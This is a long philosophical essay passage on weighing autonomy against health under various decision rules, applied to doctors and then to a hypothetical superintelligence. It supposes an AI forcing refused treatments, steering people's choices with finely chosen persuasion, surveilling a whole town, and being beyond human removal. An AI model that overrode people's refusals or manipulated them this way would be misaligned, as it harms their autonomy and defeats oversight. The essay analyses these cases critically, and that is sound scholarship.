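A nurse offers a man a flu jab, and he says yes. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that he misheard her and would otherwise have refused, so that the jab would override his wishes. If going without the jab carries no risk to his autonomy, his expected autonomy, the average of the possible levels weighted by their probabilities, is very slightly lower with it. Lexical priority would then imply that she should not give him the jab, however much good it would do him. Asking him again would reduce the chance of a mistake but wouldn't remove it.

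In practice, going without the jab is risky too, because flu might leave him too ill to make his own decisions for a while. Lexical priority then favours whichever option gives him the higher expected autonomy. Two options almost never tie exactly on expected autonomy, so health would almost never affect the choice. If one treatment would add thirty healthy years and another only one, but the first carried a one-in-a-billion greater chance of the same loss of autonomy, then under this rule the patient should have the second.

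Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that a lexical ranking of risky acts can be consistent while permitting some and forbidding others. He justifies this strictness by arguing that doing good can lose its value when someone does it by committing a wrong, as when people secure a society's happiness by torturing a child. That is plausible for torture, but it is much less plausible that a one-in-a-million chance of a misunderstanding cancels the value of protecting a man from flu.

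Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, identifies three natural positions for someone who believes in lexical priority. She can count every chance of a violation, however small, which leads to the nurse's problem. She can count only violations that are certain, but almost nothing is certain, so the priority would almost never apply. Or she can set a threshold, such as 1%, and let other goods outweigh any chance of a violation below it.

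### Two drugs at 0.6% each

Suppose a patient wants two drugs, one for her heart and one for her kidneys. Each would give her ten more healthy years whether or not she took the other, and each has a 0.6% chance of leaving her permanently unable to make her own decisions. The two risks are independent, and all the figures are hypothetical. A 1% threshold permits her to take either drug alone but not both, because the chance that at least one will harm her in this way is 1 − 0.994², or about 1.2%. It also rules out a single tablet containing both drugs.

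Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem with a case about two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. The marksman's moral theory lets him kill a deliberate attacker but never someone who unknowingly endangers people. For each skier, the chance of innocence is just below the threshold at which shooting becomes wrong, but the chance that at least one is innocent is above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* adds that it would be odd if he were allowed to shoot both with two bullets but not with a single bullet.

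The obvious reply is that the second drug becomes unacceptable once the patient has taken the first. Huemer allows that one act can rule out another in this way, as when a bomb-disposal officer can safely cut either the red wire or the blue one, but not both. But the drugs, unlike the wires, don't affect each other. A running total of risk would also be too restrictive. If it covered everything a doctor did, and each of her prescriptions had a one-in-100,000 chance of taking away a patient's autonomy, she would have to stop prescribing after about a thousand patients. Huemer makes the same point about juries, which would need stronger evidence in each trial because of the risks they had taken in earlier ones.

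In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), Aboodi, Borer and Enoch answered that the threshold should apply to each person separately. On this view, the marksman may shoot both skiers, and the doctor can keep seeing patients. But this doesn't help with the two drugs, because both drugs put the same person at risk.

Huemer also shows that a risk threshold for each person can favour spreading a grave risk over many people. He imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by firing a nuclear missile at a city chosen at random from ten, each with a million innocent inhabitants. If nobody may face more than a 10% risk of wrongful death, the soldier has to choose the missile.

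### Better ways of handling small chances

Lee-Stronach had earlier defended lexical priority in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), partly by ignoring very unlikely outcomes. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, points out that this makes the answer depend on how we divide up the outcomes. He imagines ten million identical-looking pills, ten of them poisonous and the rest painkillers, and a policy of ignoring any chance below one in five million. The chance of giving a friend a poisonous pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore, but the chance of giving her any particular poisonous pill is only one in ten million. Someone who treated each poisonous pill as a separate outcome could therefore ignore all ten.

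Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal, meaning that they would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver would need one, such as failed brakes, but picking a poisonous pill at random would not, even if it were just as improbable. On his account, the possibility that at least one of two outcomes will happen is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so if we may ignore each risk separately, we may also ignore them together. If permanent confusion is an ordinary side effect of both drugs, the patient can't ignore either risk.

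This removes the inconsistency but has odd results. We still couldn't ignore one poisonous pill among a trillion, but we could ignore the possibility of a fatal crash among a hundred million ordinary drives, even though at least one such crash is practically certain.

Discontinuity counts both the health gain and the risk to autonomy from each drug. Under the formula used earlier, in which health always contributes less than 40 units, ten more healthy years add about 1.2 units for someone who already expects 80. Losing all her autonomy would subtract 100 units, so a 0.6% chance of losing it subtracts 0.6. The second drug adds about 1.0 unit and also subtracts about 0.6, so both drugs are worth taking, separately or in one tablet. But further years could never add as much as 20 units, so no lifespan would justify a 20% chance of losing all her autonomy.

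| Rule | One drug | Both drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical priority | Refuse | Refuse |
| Lexical priority with a 1% threshold | Take | Refuse |
| Floor of 0.80 on expected autonomy | Take | Take |
| Discontinuity | Take | Take |

Discontinuity requires extreme caution from people who already have a great deal, a drawback that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes for limited values in general. Under the same formula, someone who expected 3,000 healthy years should turn down a gamble with a 94% chance of ten million healthy years and a 6% chance of only 80.

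A floor avoids both the nurse's problem and the problem of the two drugs only if it applies to expected autonomy. If the floor forbade any risk of falling below 0.80, the nurse's problem would return, and if it allowed risks of up to 1%, the problem of the two drugs would return. With both drugs, the patient's expected autonomy is about 0.988, well above the floor. But a floor for each person still has the fault that Huemer found in the soldier's case. It forbids exposing one person to a 21% chance of losing all her autonomy, but permits exposing a million people to a 19% chance, even though about 190,000 of them would lose all their autonomy.

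A constraint on the agent's own acts, such as a ban on overriding refusals, causes less trouble because doctors usually know whether a patient has refused. But sometimes they are unsure, as when an unconscious man needs a transfusion and his sister vaguely remembers him saying he would never accept one. An absolute ban leaves open how sure the doctors must be, and any answer leads back to Huemer's three positions.

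If a large enough benefit can override the constraint, Huemer's proposal offers a simple way to handle risk, which is to count a chance p of violating a requirement p times as much as a certain violation. If overriding a clear refusal took eight extra healthy years to justify, a 0.6% chance of overriding one would take about two and a half extra healthy weeks to justify, and two such chances would take about five.

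### From a managed life to a chosen lunch

Most people who think no amount of health could make up for a fully managed life would accept a small gain in health as compensation for letting somebody else choose their lunch. If enough lunches chosen for them were as bad as years of complete control, and the compensation for each simply added up, some amount of health would make up for complete control too. To avoid this conclusion, they have to say that complete control is worse than any number of such lunches. Under lexical priority, the conclusion doesn't follow because no gain in health makes up for even one such lunch, but that is as implausible as what the rule implied about the unrequested blood test.

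Imagine a hundred kinds of day, in each of which a person faces a hundred decisions. On the worst day, somebody else makes all of them. On the next, somebody else makes 99, and so on down to a day when somebody else chooses only her lunch. The earlier argument from small steps suggests that a priority rule must break between some two neighbouring days on this list, but it leaves open how sharp the break must be.

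Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, distinguish strong from weak superiority, which correspond respectively to Griffin's trumping and discontinuity. Applied to bad things, the strong claim is that a single day of complete control is worse than any number of lunches chosen by someone else, while the weak claim is that some number of such days, perhaps ten years' worth, is.

In *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that a weak gap between neighbours is unavoidable. Knutsson sets out the reasoning for bad things. Somewhere down the list is the first kind of day for which some number of completely controlled days is worse than any number of days of that kind. Suppose it is the day with 40 decisions taken away, and that 1,000 completely controlled days are worse than any number of those. The day with 41 decisions taken away came earlier on the list, so some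 number of those days must be at least as bad as the 1,000 completely controlled days. That number of days with 41 decisions taken away is therefore worse than any number of days with 40 taken away.

A list can have a strong gap between its ends without having one between any two neighbours, so the proof does not show that a single 41-decision day is worse than any number of 40-decision days. The table illustrates this with three kinds of day and hypothetical units of harm. Each extra day adds less harm than the one before, and the total approaches a limit without reaching it.

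| Kind of day | Harm of one day | Limit for any number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Complete control | 1.5 | 3 |
| Half control | 0.75 | 2 |
| Chosen lunch | 0.5 | 1 |

One day of complete control is worse than any number of chosen lunches, because 1.5 is greater than 1. But enough half-controlled days are worse than one day of complete control, and enough chosen lunches are worse than one half-controlled day. Each step is fairly modest, but together the steps produce an extreme difference.

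This works only because the harm levels off. Suppose instead that every day does as much harm as the one before. If 500 of the 40-decision days were as bad as one 41-decision day, 500,000 of them would be as bad as a thousand 41-decision days. So if some number of 41-decision days is worse than any number of 40-decision days, a single 41-decision day must be too. Cato (2026) shows in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* that this result follows from a weak version of independence, which is roughly the assumption that what one item adds doesn't depend on what is already there. Anyone who thinks these harms add up would have to accept that losing 41 decisions on one day is worse than losing 40 every day for life, which is very hard to believe.

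The original proof also assumes that any two amounts can be ranked. Knutsson explains that without this assumption, the proof shows only that no number of the milder bads is worse than a certain number of their neighbours. Some numbers of the milder bads might be neither better nor worse than that number of neighbours, which is much easier to accept.

A defender of priority could also argue that something important happens at the break. Knutsson reports that Dorsey explains superiority by the importance of life projects. If other people take over more and more of a novelist's day, she eventually can't write novels, and that differs in kind from losing her choice of lunch. That is a good reason to treat the two ends of the list differently. But they could do this a minute at a time, and no single minute would end her career.

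A floor passes this test if it limits what other people may do, just as a country can set a speed limit of 70 miles an hour without believing that driving at 71 is far more dangerous than driving at 70. Discontinuity passes if its supporters accept a weak gap and can explain why the harm levels off. This argument doesn't affect a ban on overriding refusals, because the ban doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

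### More autonomous years or a higher level

The treatment the woman refused would lower her level of autonomy but raise her lifetime total from 80 to 85.5 autonomous years (years multiplied by level of autonomy). Someone who gave lexical priority to the total would therefore impose the treatment for the sake of her autonomy, while someone who gave priority to the level would not.

The figure of 80 depends on the assumption that she has no autonomy once her health fails. Suppose instead that she would live to 90 either way, and that without treatment her autonomy from 80 onwards would be 0.60. She would then have 86 autonomous years without treatment and 85.5 with it, so the rule would favour leaving her alone. If her autonomy in those years were 0.50, the rule would favour treating her. Whether her doctors respected her refusal would therefore depend on their forecast of her autonomy in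 her eighties.

Priority for lifetime autonomy also permits much greater interference. A woman who lived to 161 with an autonomy of 0.50 would have 80.5 autonomous years. The rule ranks her life above a fully self-directed life of 80 years, although other people would control half of hers. Anyone who wanted a priority rule because a long managed life seemed worse than a shorter self-directed one should reject this version.

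Giving priority to the average level has the opposite fault. Suppose someone runs her own life until 80, then spends five happy years in a care home with an autonomy of 0.80. Her lifetime average is about 0.99, but it would have been 1.00 if she had died the day she moved in. The rule implies dying then would have been better for her, however much she enjoyed those five years.

### Dworkin and the slavery contract

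In his early essay on paternalism, Dworkin argues that concern for a person's freedom can itself justify interfering with him. He starts from an exception Mill made for contracts in which a man sells himself into slavery. Mill wrote that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free," and he thought such a contract should be void because the man would be giving up all later use of his liberty.

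Dworkin rejects part of Mill's argument. The man enters the slavery contract freely, so he may be right that it serves his interests. Dworkin thinks the better reason for voiding it is to preserve the man's ability to make choices later. From this he derives what he calls a very narrow principle, that paternalism is justified only to preserve a wider range of freedom for the person concerned. For suicide, another irreversible decision, he thinks rational people would accept an enforced waiting period as insurance against temporary despair, but not an absolute ban.

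If "a wider range of freedom" meant more autonomous years, Dworkin's principle would support treating the woman. But the slavery example doesn't require that reading. The man would spend years under somebody else's control, whereas the woman's refusal doesn't put anyone in charge of her. A floor can explain the difference if it limits what other people may take from her. A floor that other people had to keep her above would give her doctors a reason to override her refusal if illness would take her below 0.80 at 82.

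A floor also has to apply over some period. Dworkin gives the example of Odysseus, who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders so that he could hear the Sirens safely. A floor at every moment would forbid this, and general anaesthetics too. A floor on the lifetime average would be too lax, since a man who had been free for forty years could spend the next ten as a slave and still average 0.80. A floor on average autonomy over any twelve months would allow the mast and the anaesthetic but forbid the slavery.

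A constraint against overriding refusals protects the woman more directly, because it limits what her doctors may do and gives them no total to increase. It can also explain why courts shouldn't enforce the slavery contract. If the man ran away and a court sent him back, it would be overriding his current refusal. If the court declined to enforce the contract, he could still work for the same master as long as he liked. Feinberg can't use this argument so easily, because he allowed competent adults to bind their future selves.

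## Applying each rule to a superintelligence

A doctor who overrides the woman has one treatment to give, but a superintelligence might invent a new one every week. A rule that does little harm when a doctor follows it could therefore have very different results when a superintelligence follows it.

To isolate the effect of each rule, assume that the superintelligence acts on a true list of the goods that make a person's life go well. This is a large assumption, because it treats two problems as solved. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* points out that a very powerful AI need not act on moral truths. One built to make paperclips would go on making them even if it understood ethics. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which discusses AI designed to help people flourish, asks who, if anyone, has the standing to say what flourishing is. Assume also that the superintelligence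 does whatever raises the woman's well-being, W, whether or not she consents.

### Twenty treatments in turn

Suppose the superintelligence considers 20 treatments one after another. The first is the one the woman has already refused, and each would add ten healthy years to her life and lower her autonomy by 0.05. The superintelligence gives her only the treatments that raise W. The table shows her outcome under each rule, and how many treatments she would get if each added 100 years instead of ten. All the figures are hypothetical, as before.

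| Rule | Treatments given | Final autonomy | Final healthy years | Treatments given if each adds 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: W = H + 100A | 20 | 0 | 280 | 20 |
| Sum with a square root: W = H + 100√A | 19 | 0.05 | 270 | 20 |
| Product: W = H × A | 6 | 0.70 | 140 | 10 |
| Sum with a floor of 0.80 | 4 | 0.80 | 120 | 4 |
| Discontinuity: W = 100A + 40H/(H + 80) | 0 | 1.00 | 80 | 1 |
| Lexical priority | 0 | 1.00 | 80 | 0 |

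Under the sum rule, W rises from 180 to 280, and the woman ends up with no control over her life. Each treatment takes away autonomy worth five healthy years and gives her ten healthy years. The twentieth treatment raises W by as much as the first, so anyone who approves of the first because it raises W has no reason to object to the rest.

Changing the weight doesn't produce a sensible stopping point. At w = 199, the superintelligence gives her all 20 treatments, and she loses all her autonomy for a net gain of one healthy year. At w = 201, it gives her none.

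With the square root, each loss of autonomy counts for more when less autonomy remains, which fits the British survey in which people cared most about the lowest levels of each capability. Losing the first 0.05 counts as much as losing about 2.5 healthy years, the nineteenth about 9.3 and the last about 22.4. The superintelligence therefore stops when the woman has 0.05 left, so she is hardly better protected than under the plain sum. If each treatment added 100 years, it would take the last 0.05 as well.

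Under the product rule, the superintelligence stops much earlier because the value of each good depends on the other. The seventh treatment would add ten years at an autonomy of 0.65, worth 6.5 units, but it would also reduce the value of the 140 years she already has by 7 units. If every treatment adds the same number of years, the superintelligence never gives more than ten treatments under this rule, however large the gains, but her autonomy could still fall to 0.50.

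A floor stops the process at exactly 0.80. A superintelligence that took every worthwhile trade would bring everyone down to the floor, because it would treat the 0.20 above it as available to trade. People who favour a floor probably imagine instead that most lives would stay well above it and only a few would come near it.

These results depend above all on the assumption that the gains never shrink. If each treatment added 10% less than the one before, the superintelligence would give only seven treatments under the sum rule and leave the woman's autonomy at 0.65. Medical gains often shrink because curing one disease leaves a patient exposed to others. A superintelligence might keep finding equally good treatments for much longer than human researchers could, but probably not forever.

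The sum and product rules also assume that the two-hundredth healthy year is worth as much to her as the eightieth. The discontinuity formula drops this assumption, so under it the superintelligence gives her no treatments when each adds ten years and only one when each adds 100.

The results also depend on the assumption that every treatment reduces autonomy by another 0.05. In practice the losses might overlap, since a woman who already lets an AI plan her meals loses little if it plans her snacks too. The results also depend on the superintelligence considering each treatment separately. If it had to give all 20 or none, it would still give all of them under either version of the sum, but none under the product rule.

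Finally, the example counts only her well-being. A ban on overriding refusals would stop the superintelligence at the first treatment she refused, whatever the value of W, and would let her have all 20 if she wanted them.

### A modest weight in capable hands

Large enough medical gains can outweigh any fixed weight on autonomy, even one that seemed very protective in a hospital. At w = 1,000, a fall of 0.05 in the woman's autonomy counts as much as losing 50 healthy years, so a gain of ten years is far too little to make up for it. But if the superintelligence found treatments that added 51 years each, it would give her all 20.

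A superintelligence would also have far more occasions to intervene. A doctor might see the woman twice a year, whereas an AI that ran her home, car and phone could influence what she ate, when she slept and which road she took. Suppose that each small interference lowers her autonomy by 0.0001 and adds one healthy week. At w = 100, each loss of autonomy is worth less than four days, so every interference benefits her on balance. She might never notice any single interference, but at three a day her autonomy would reach 0 in a little over nine years.

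Mill's claim that people know their own good better than outsiders do would no longer hold. If a superintelligence could tell which 60 of the 100 people who refused treatment in the earlier example would gain from it and which 40 would lose, it would treat only the 60, adding 300 healthy years without causing harm. Anyone who opposed paternalism only because officials make mistakes would no longer have a reason to object.

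But knowing more about a person can also give a superintelligence reason to leave her alone. Suppose one patient refuses a treatment on a whim, and overriding her would lower her autonomy by only 0.01. Another refuses because of a commitment she has built her life around, and overriding her would lower it by 0.12. At w = 100, these losses are equivalent to one and twelve years of life, so if treatment would give each patient ten extra years, a superintelligence would override the first and respect the second's refusal.

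An able agent would also have better ways to help than force. It could explain what the treatment does and answer the woman's questions at any hour. Suppose honest advice had a 60% chance of changing her mind. Advice alone would then be worth six healthy years on average, while imposing the treatment is worth five at w = 100. But the superintelligence could advise her first and treat her by force only if she still refused, which would be worth eight years on average. So a modest weight makes force a last resort but doesn't rule it out.

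A superintelligence could also invent ways to remove the causes of many refusals. If the woman disliked having to decide at 40, it might develop a version of the treatment that worked just as well at 79. If she worried about changing her mind, it might make the treatment reversible. Once she freely accepts, she gains ten years and loses no autonomy. That is better than force under every rule in the table, including lexical priority, since health breaks the tie. Even w = 1 would be enough for the superintelligence to prefer her agreement.

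This is a good reason to think that a capable and benevolent agent would rarely need to override anyone. It helps least with people who refuse on principle. If the woman had planned her life around its natural length, no life-extending treatment would suit her, and the superintelligence could give her ten more years only against her will. It would rarely use force, but when it did, it would tend to use it on the people whose refusals mattered most to them.

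Advice can do harm too. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), which asks how well standard welfare economics would apply to an economy with superintelligent agents, notes that such agents could model and manipulate human preferences. If a superintelligence could predict how the woman would respond to every possible sentence, it could choose the one that would make her agree. It would never override a refusal, so a scale that counted only overridden refusals would leave her autonomy at 1.00. On Cholbi's ranking, this could be worse than drugging her tea, because it interferes with how she weighs her options.

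Arbital separates valid arguments from arguments that merely change someone's mind, such as, at the extreme, a pattern of rotating pixels that hacks a human brain. It distinguishes the two by standards that people would themselves endorse, which is sensible but hard to turn into a test. For example, a true and relevant fact might persuade the woman better than any trick if she is told it when she is most frightened.

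### Two ways lexical priority can fail

The effects of giving a superintelligence lexical priority depend on whether the rule limits the superintelligence's own actions or makes autonomy a quantity for it to increase. The rule may look like the safest one to give it because the woman's autonomy stays at 1.00 throughout the example.

Suppose autonomy is a limit, so that the superintelligence may never lower anyone's autonomy, however much good that would do them. Ten million people would rather not wear seat belts. The superintelligence could design cars that won't start until everyone has a belt on, which would lower each objector's autonomy by 0.0001 and add a tenth of a healthy year to the average objector's life. Under this rule, it must let the cars start without belts fastened, even though the objectors would lose a million healthy years in total and many of them would die young.

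A superintelligence's ability to forecast would also make the rule stricter. A nurse giving flu jabs can treat two options as tied on autonomy because she can't detect a difference of one in a billion, but a superintelligence might detect it and so never consider health.

Suppose the superintelligence must increase autonomy. If it counts autonomous years over a lifetime, it would force treatment on the woman, and it might also impose the bans on tobacco and fried food that Arneson feared. As it got better at forecasting illness and accidents, it would find more choices to forbid.

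Protecting people from one another could lead to even more control. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, ten will each lose 0.50 of their autonomy to domineering relatives or employers, a total of 5. The superintelligence can prevent this by watching everybody all the time, which would lower each person's autonomy by 0.004, a total of 4. If the superintelligence puts autonomy first and adds up the losses, it must watch everybody, even if the strain of constant surveillance takes five healthy years from each person. The town would then give up 5,000 healthy years to avoid a net autonomy loss of 1.

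A superintelligence that had to maximize autonomy before improving health might never turn to medicine, because it could always find another small gain in autonomy to make. Rawls worried that if a first requirement can never be fully satisfied, later ones never take effect, and that worry applies most strongly to such an agent.

A ban on overriding refusals wouldn't justify surveillance or compulsory treatment, but it would require the superintelligence to let ten million people drive without seat belts. Some people will accept this because they want competent adults left alone, but they should do so knowing how many of those adults will die.

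### Help that leaves a person nothing to do

In all of these cases, the superintelligence either overrides someone or doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, describes in *Free to Optimize* (2009) how an AI could also take control of someone's future without opposing anything he does. The AI's goal is for a man to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 on his own, so it gives him $250.

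On one view, the man made 99.975% of the money. On another, his work made no difference, because if he had been going to stay idle, an AI with the same aim would have predicted it and given him the whole million. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives the man a million dollars as a general policy and leaves him to earn $999,750 on top. This second AI gives him 4,000 times as much but arguably interferes less, because every dollar he earns adds to what he ends up with.

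The same contrast applies to health. Suppose that regular exercise would raise a woman's healthy lifespan from 80 to 88. One superintelligence tops everybody up to exactly 90, giving her two extra years if she exercises and ten if she doesn't, so exercising no longer lengthens her healthy life. Another gives everybody ten extra years, so she reaches 98 if she exercises and 90 if she doesn't. The second helps her more if she exercises and just as much if she doesn't, yet it leaves the length of her healthy life partly up to her.

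Yudkowsky concludes that people have a legitimate desire not to be "optimized too hard" by an outside agent, and that a friendly AI should respect it. He admits that this makes the AI's task awkward, because people then care about how the AI reaches its decisions as well as what it gives them. A commenter replied that what matters is what the AI would have done if the person had worked harder or less hard. That test is easier to apply because nobody has to inspect the AI's reasoning.

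If he is right, measuring autonomy by counting overridden refusals would miss a large part of what people could lose. The woman who gets topped up to 90 has refused nothing, and nobody has deceived or coerced her. A superintelligence that used this measure would record no loss, and would top her up even if it gave autonomy lexical priority.

Yudkowsky also worries that people who expect reliable help stop using their own strength, as some children with huge trust funds do. An AI could try to avoid this by pretending that its help was unreliable, but he objects that people want to steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do. His objection is close to the intuition about the secret despot.

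His tentative solution is for the AI to improve the rules of the world and then leave people to work with them. Gravity acts the same way on everyone, so engineers design aeroplanes around it rather than appealing for exceptions. Rules that were less harsh than nature's but equally stable would help people without making their plans depend on anyone's decisions about them.

Stable rules would suit someone who wants her efforts to count, but they wouldn't protect the woman who refused the treatment. If the superintelligence changed human biology so that everyone aged more slowly, she would get her ten extra years anyway. On Wall's account of options, she would lose about as much as if a doctor had singled her out. An exemption would solve her problem, but the superintelligence would then have to respond to individual requests again, at least for exemptions.

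Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a future in which superintelligence has gone well and human effort is no longer necessary for any practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumental." Arena Magazine's *a solved world* describes one of the harder cases, an AI nanny that would raise a child better than the child's parents could. The parents would lose something even if nobody took the child away. They could still insist on raising the child themselves, but they would know that the child was worse off for it.

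In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), Bostrom suggests that people could create purpose by setting themselves goals that include limits on how to achieve them. A golfer wants to get the ball in the hole using only a club, and someone could similarly aim to learn the piano without technological shortcuts. This would preserve what Goodman calls process goods, which lie in doing an activity well, but only as long as the superintelligence respected those limits.

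Those limits are hardest to respect when somebody's life is in danger. *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses Bostrom's brief mention of zones where utopian technology doesn't operate, so a climber on Everest could really die. The review asks what should happen if she falls into a crevasse and shouts that she regrets her choice. A superintelligence that followed the sum rule would rescue her whether or not she called out, since decades of life would outweigh a small loss of autonomy. But if climbers knew this, the danger would no longer be real, and nobody could have the climb the zone was meant to offer.

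A ban on overriding refusals would let the superintelligence rescue her as soon as she asked. Feinberg's view might not, since he allowed people to bind their future selves. The reviewer suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand, but leaves open whether zones without a safe word should be legal.

The review also describes a story in the book about trustees who must spend an enormous fortune for the good of a space heater. They connect it to an AI, and it gradually becomes superintelligent. A character then asks whether the trustees should have stopped if the newly connected heater had asked to remain an ordinary heater. This resembles the woman's refusal, except that the benefit is almost unlimited and the recipient becomes a very different kind of being. The enhanced heater would probably approve of the trustees' decision, but as Parfit's evening with *King Lear* showed, its contentment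 wouldn't prove that the outcome was better.

Bostrom is optimistic about such a future. In a review also called *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) reports Bostrom's suggestion that great pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning, but objects that the book doesn't explain how to weigh different sources of value against one another. Without that explanation, we can't tell whether the pleasure and beauty would be enough. The same problem arises for autonomy. Under the sum rule, enough pleasure would make up for having nothing useful to do, but under a floor or a discontinuity it might not.

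### Safety bought with autonomy

The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold argue that safety may require giving up some autonomy. Humans treat one another and other animals badly, so an AI that copied human behaviour would magnify the harm. They therefore want powerful machines to be better than people ethically as well as cognitively. But people who put themselves in the hands of such moral guides might lose their autonomy, which Price and Vold call the destination problem. They ask whether anyone wants "a life in a well-curated moral zoo", since the machines might guide people so well that nobody noticed the limits on them.

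Most of their examples aren't paternalistic. Taking away the freedom to keep slaves, to put children to work in factories or to favour one's own tribe protects other people, and hardly anyone who gives autonomy priority thinks it includes a right to own slaves. Their example from health care is an AI that allocates resources more fairly and efficiently than people do, but takes away some of the discretion senior doctors now have. That discretion is mostly power over patients' treatment, so losing it does little to stop the doctors from running their own lives.

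The abilities that would let a superintelligence stop people from harming others would also let it stop them from harming themselves. If it could detect that someone was planning a murder, for example, it could probably also detect that someone was about to smoke. Whether it let them smoke would then depend entirely on the rule it follows.

A hedonist has no reason to object to a restriction that nobody notices. On Wall's view, the harm depends on whether the restriction rules out something a person needs for the life she has chosen, and she might never encounter most of the restrictions. But if the machines had also shaped her desires so that she never wanted anything they ruled out, the fact that she never encountered a restriction would be little evidence that she was unharmed.

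### A master who never interferes

A different objection applies to every rule, including lexical priority. Suppose the superintelligence leaves the woman alone and always will. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that she would still be unfree, because it could interfere whenever it chose. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once said that if we were lucky, machines might keep us as pets, and Sparrow replies that even a kind owner still has power over a pet.

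He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. On this theory, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to take account of the other's interests as she judges them. A benevolent dictator dominates his subjects even if he does only what is good for them. Democratic governments can avoid domination because citizens can contest their decisions and eventually remove them from power.

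Nobody could remove a superintelligence that could defeat any human attempt to limit it. Sparrow thinks people would depend on the will of even an AI that was certain never to want to harm them, because it could harm them if it did want to. He thinks they would stay free only if it were unable to act against them, and he doubts anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. He also expects people to try to please it, as pets do their owners, and to find it hard to plan their lives while wondering how it will react.

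*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains why the usual republican remedies may not work. When an institution dominates people, they can reform it, restrict its powers or replace its officials. If the domination comes from the difference in ability itself, there is no faulty institution to fix. It is also unclear what it would mean to contest the decisions of an agent far better at arguing than its critics.

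In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that Sparrow's argument would apply equally to God. God would be more powerful than any AI, nobody could overthrow him, and his goodness wouldn't make his power less complete. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Luck expects people who want God to exist to reject one of its premises. Some people will accept the conclusion instead, and the comparison won't persuade them.

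Luck argues that people should want to be "optimally free" rather than completely free, which means as free as possible while something wise enough can still stop them when that is right. He imagines that humanity becomes decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. An AI that could never act against human interests would let this happen. Luck prefers an AI that could, because it would step in.

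This example supports a power to protect others, in this case aliens, but not a power to give the woman her treatment. Luck's other example is closer to paternalism. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would sacrifice adequate care and intimacy. But children can't yet run their own lives, and Luck says he is not arguing that humans are like children in this respect. He also isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

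Another reply is that republican freedom and autonomy are different goods. A woman who makes every decision herself, by her own values, directs her own life even if the superintelligence could stop her. If so, as Wall's view of autonomy suggests, Sparrow could be right that she is unfree even though her autonomy stays at 1.00. But if she spends her days guessing what the superintelligence would like, its power is affecting her decisions and reducing her autonomy too.

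Someone who thinks domination itself reduces autonomy can include it in the weighing, since Pettit, as Luck notes, allows that domination comes in degrees. Suppose living under the superintelligence's power lowers the woman's autonomy to 0.90 before it has done anything. Under the sum rule with w = 100, that counts as much as losing ten healthy years, so the superintelligence would still be good for her if it cured enough diseases to give her thirty more. With a floor of 0.80, she could have only two of the 20 treatments instead of four. Under lexical priority, its existence would be bad for her whatever it cured. Sparrow doesn't go quite that far. He says the benefits would have to be spectacular, but accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

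## Writing autonomy into AI objectives and instructions

Researchers and companies already have to decide how much control today's AI systems should leave to people, though nobody has yet had to choose a rule for a superintelligence. Some build the answer into the quantity an AI learns to increase, while others write it as instructions in ordinary language.

### Training an AI to put one objective first

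In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns a policy, or way of choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. A designer who wants a single reward to cover both autonomy and health has to combine them, for example by adding them, as the sum rule does. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents training algorithms that keep the rewards separate and give the first lexical priority. They look for the policies that earn the most of the first reward, then choose whichever of those earns the most of the second.

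An AI that learns from experience can only estimate how good each action is, and two estimates almost never tie exactly. The algorithms therefore treat actions as tied if their estimated values differ by less than a small amount, called the slack. For one family of algorithms, Skalse and colleagues prove that training ends in the lexically best policy if, among other conditions, the slack is smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. They acknowledge that this difference generally can't be known in advance. Because autonomy can vary by tiny amounts, slack that small would bring back the problem of the nurse with the flu jab, in which health almost never counts.

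Their experiments mostly used a slack of 0.1%, 1% or 5% of the best value available. In a hypothetical example, an AI that puts autonomy first can leave the woman alone (autonomy 1.00, 80 healthy years), pester her about her diet (0.995, 81 years) or impose the treatment (0.95, 90 years).

| Slack | Lowest autonomy that counts as tied with 1.00 | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | Leaves her alone |
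| 0.1% | 0.999 | Leaves her alone |
| 1% | 0.99 | Pesters her |
| 5% | 0.95 | Imposes the treatment |

With 5% slack, an AI that officially puts autonomy first gives the woman the treatment she refused. If the only other option were to leave her alone, the AI would treat her even for one extra day of healthy life, because it ignores autonomy when choosing between options it treats as tied. Under the sum rule, even a weight of 1 would require about 18 extra healthy days. So slack can make a priority rule less protective against small losses than almost any ordinary weight.

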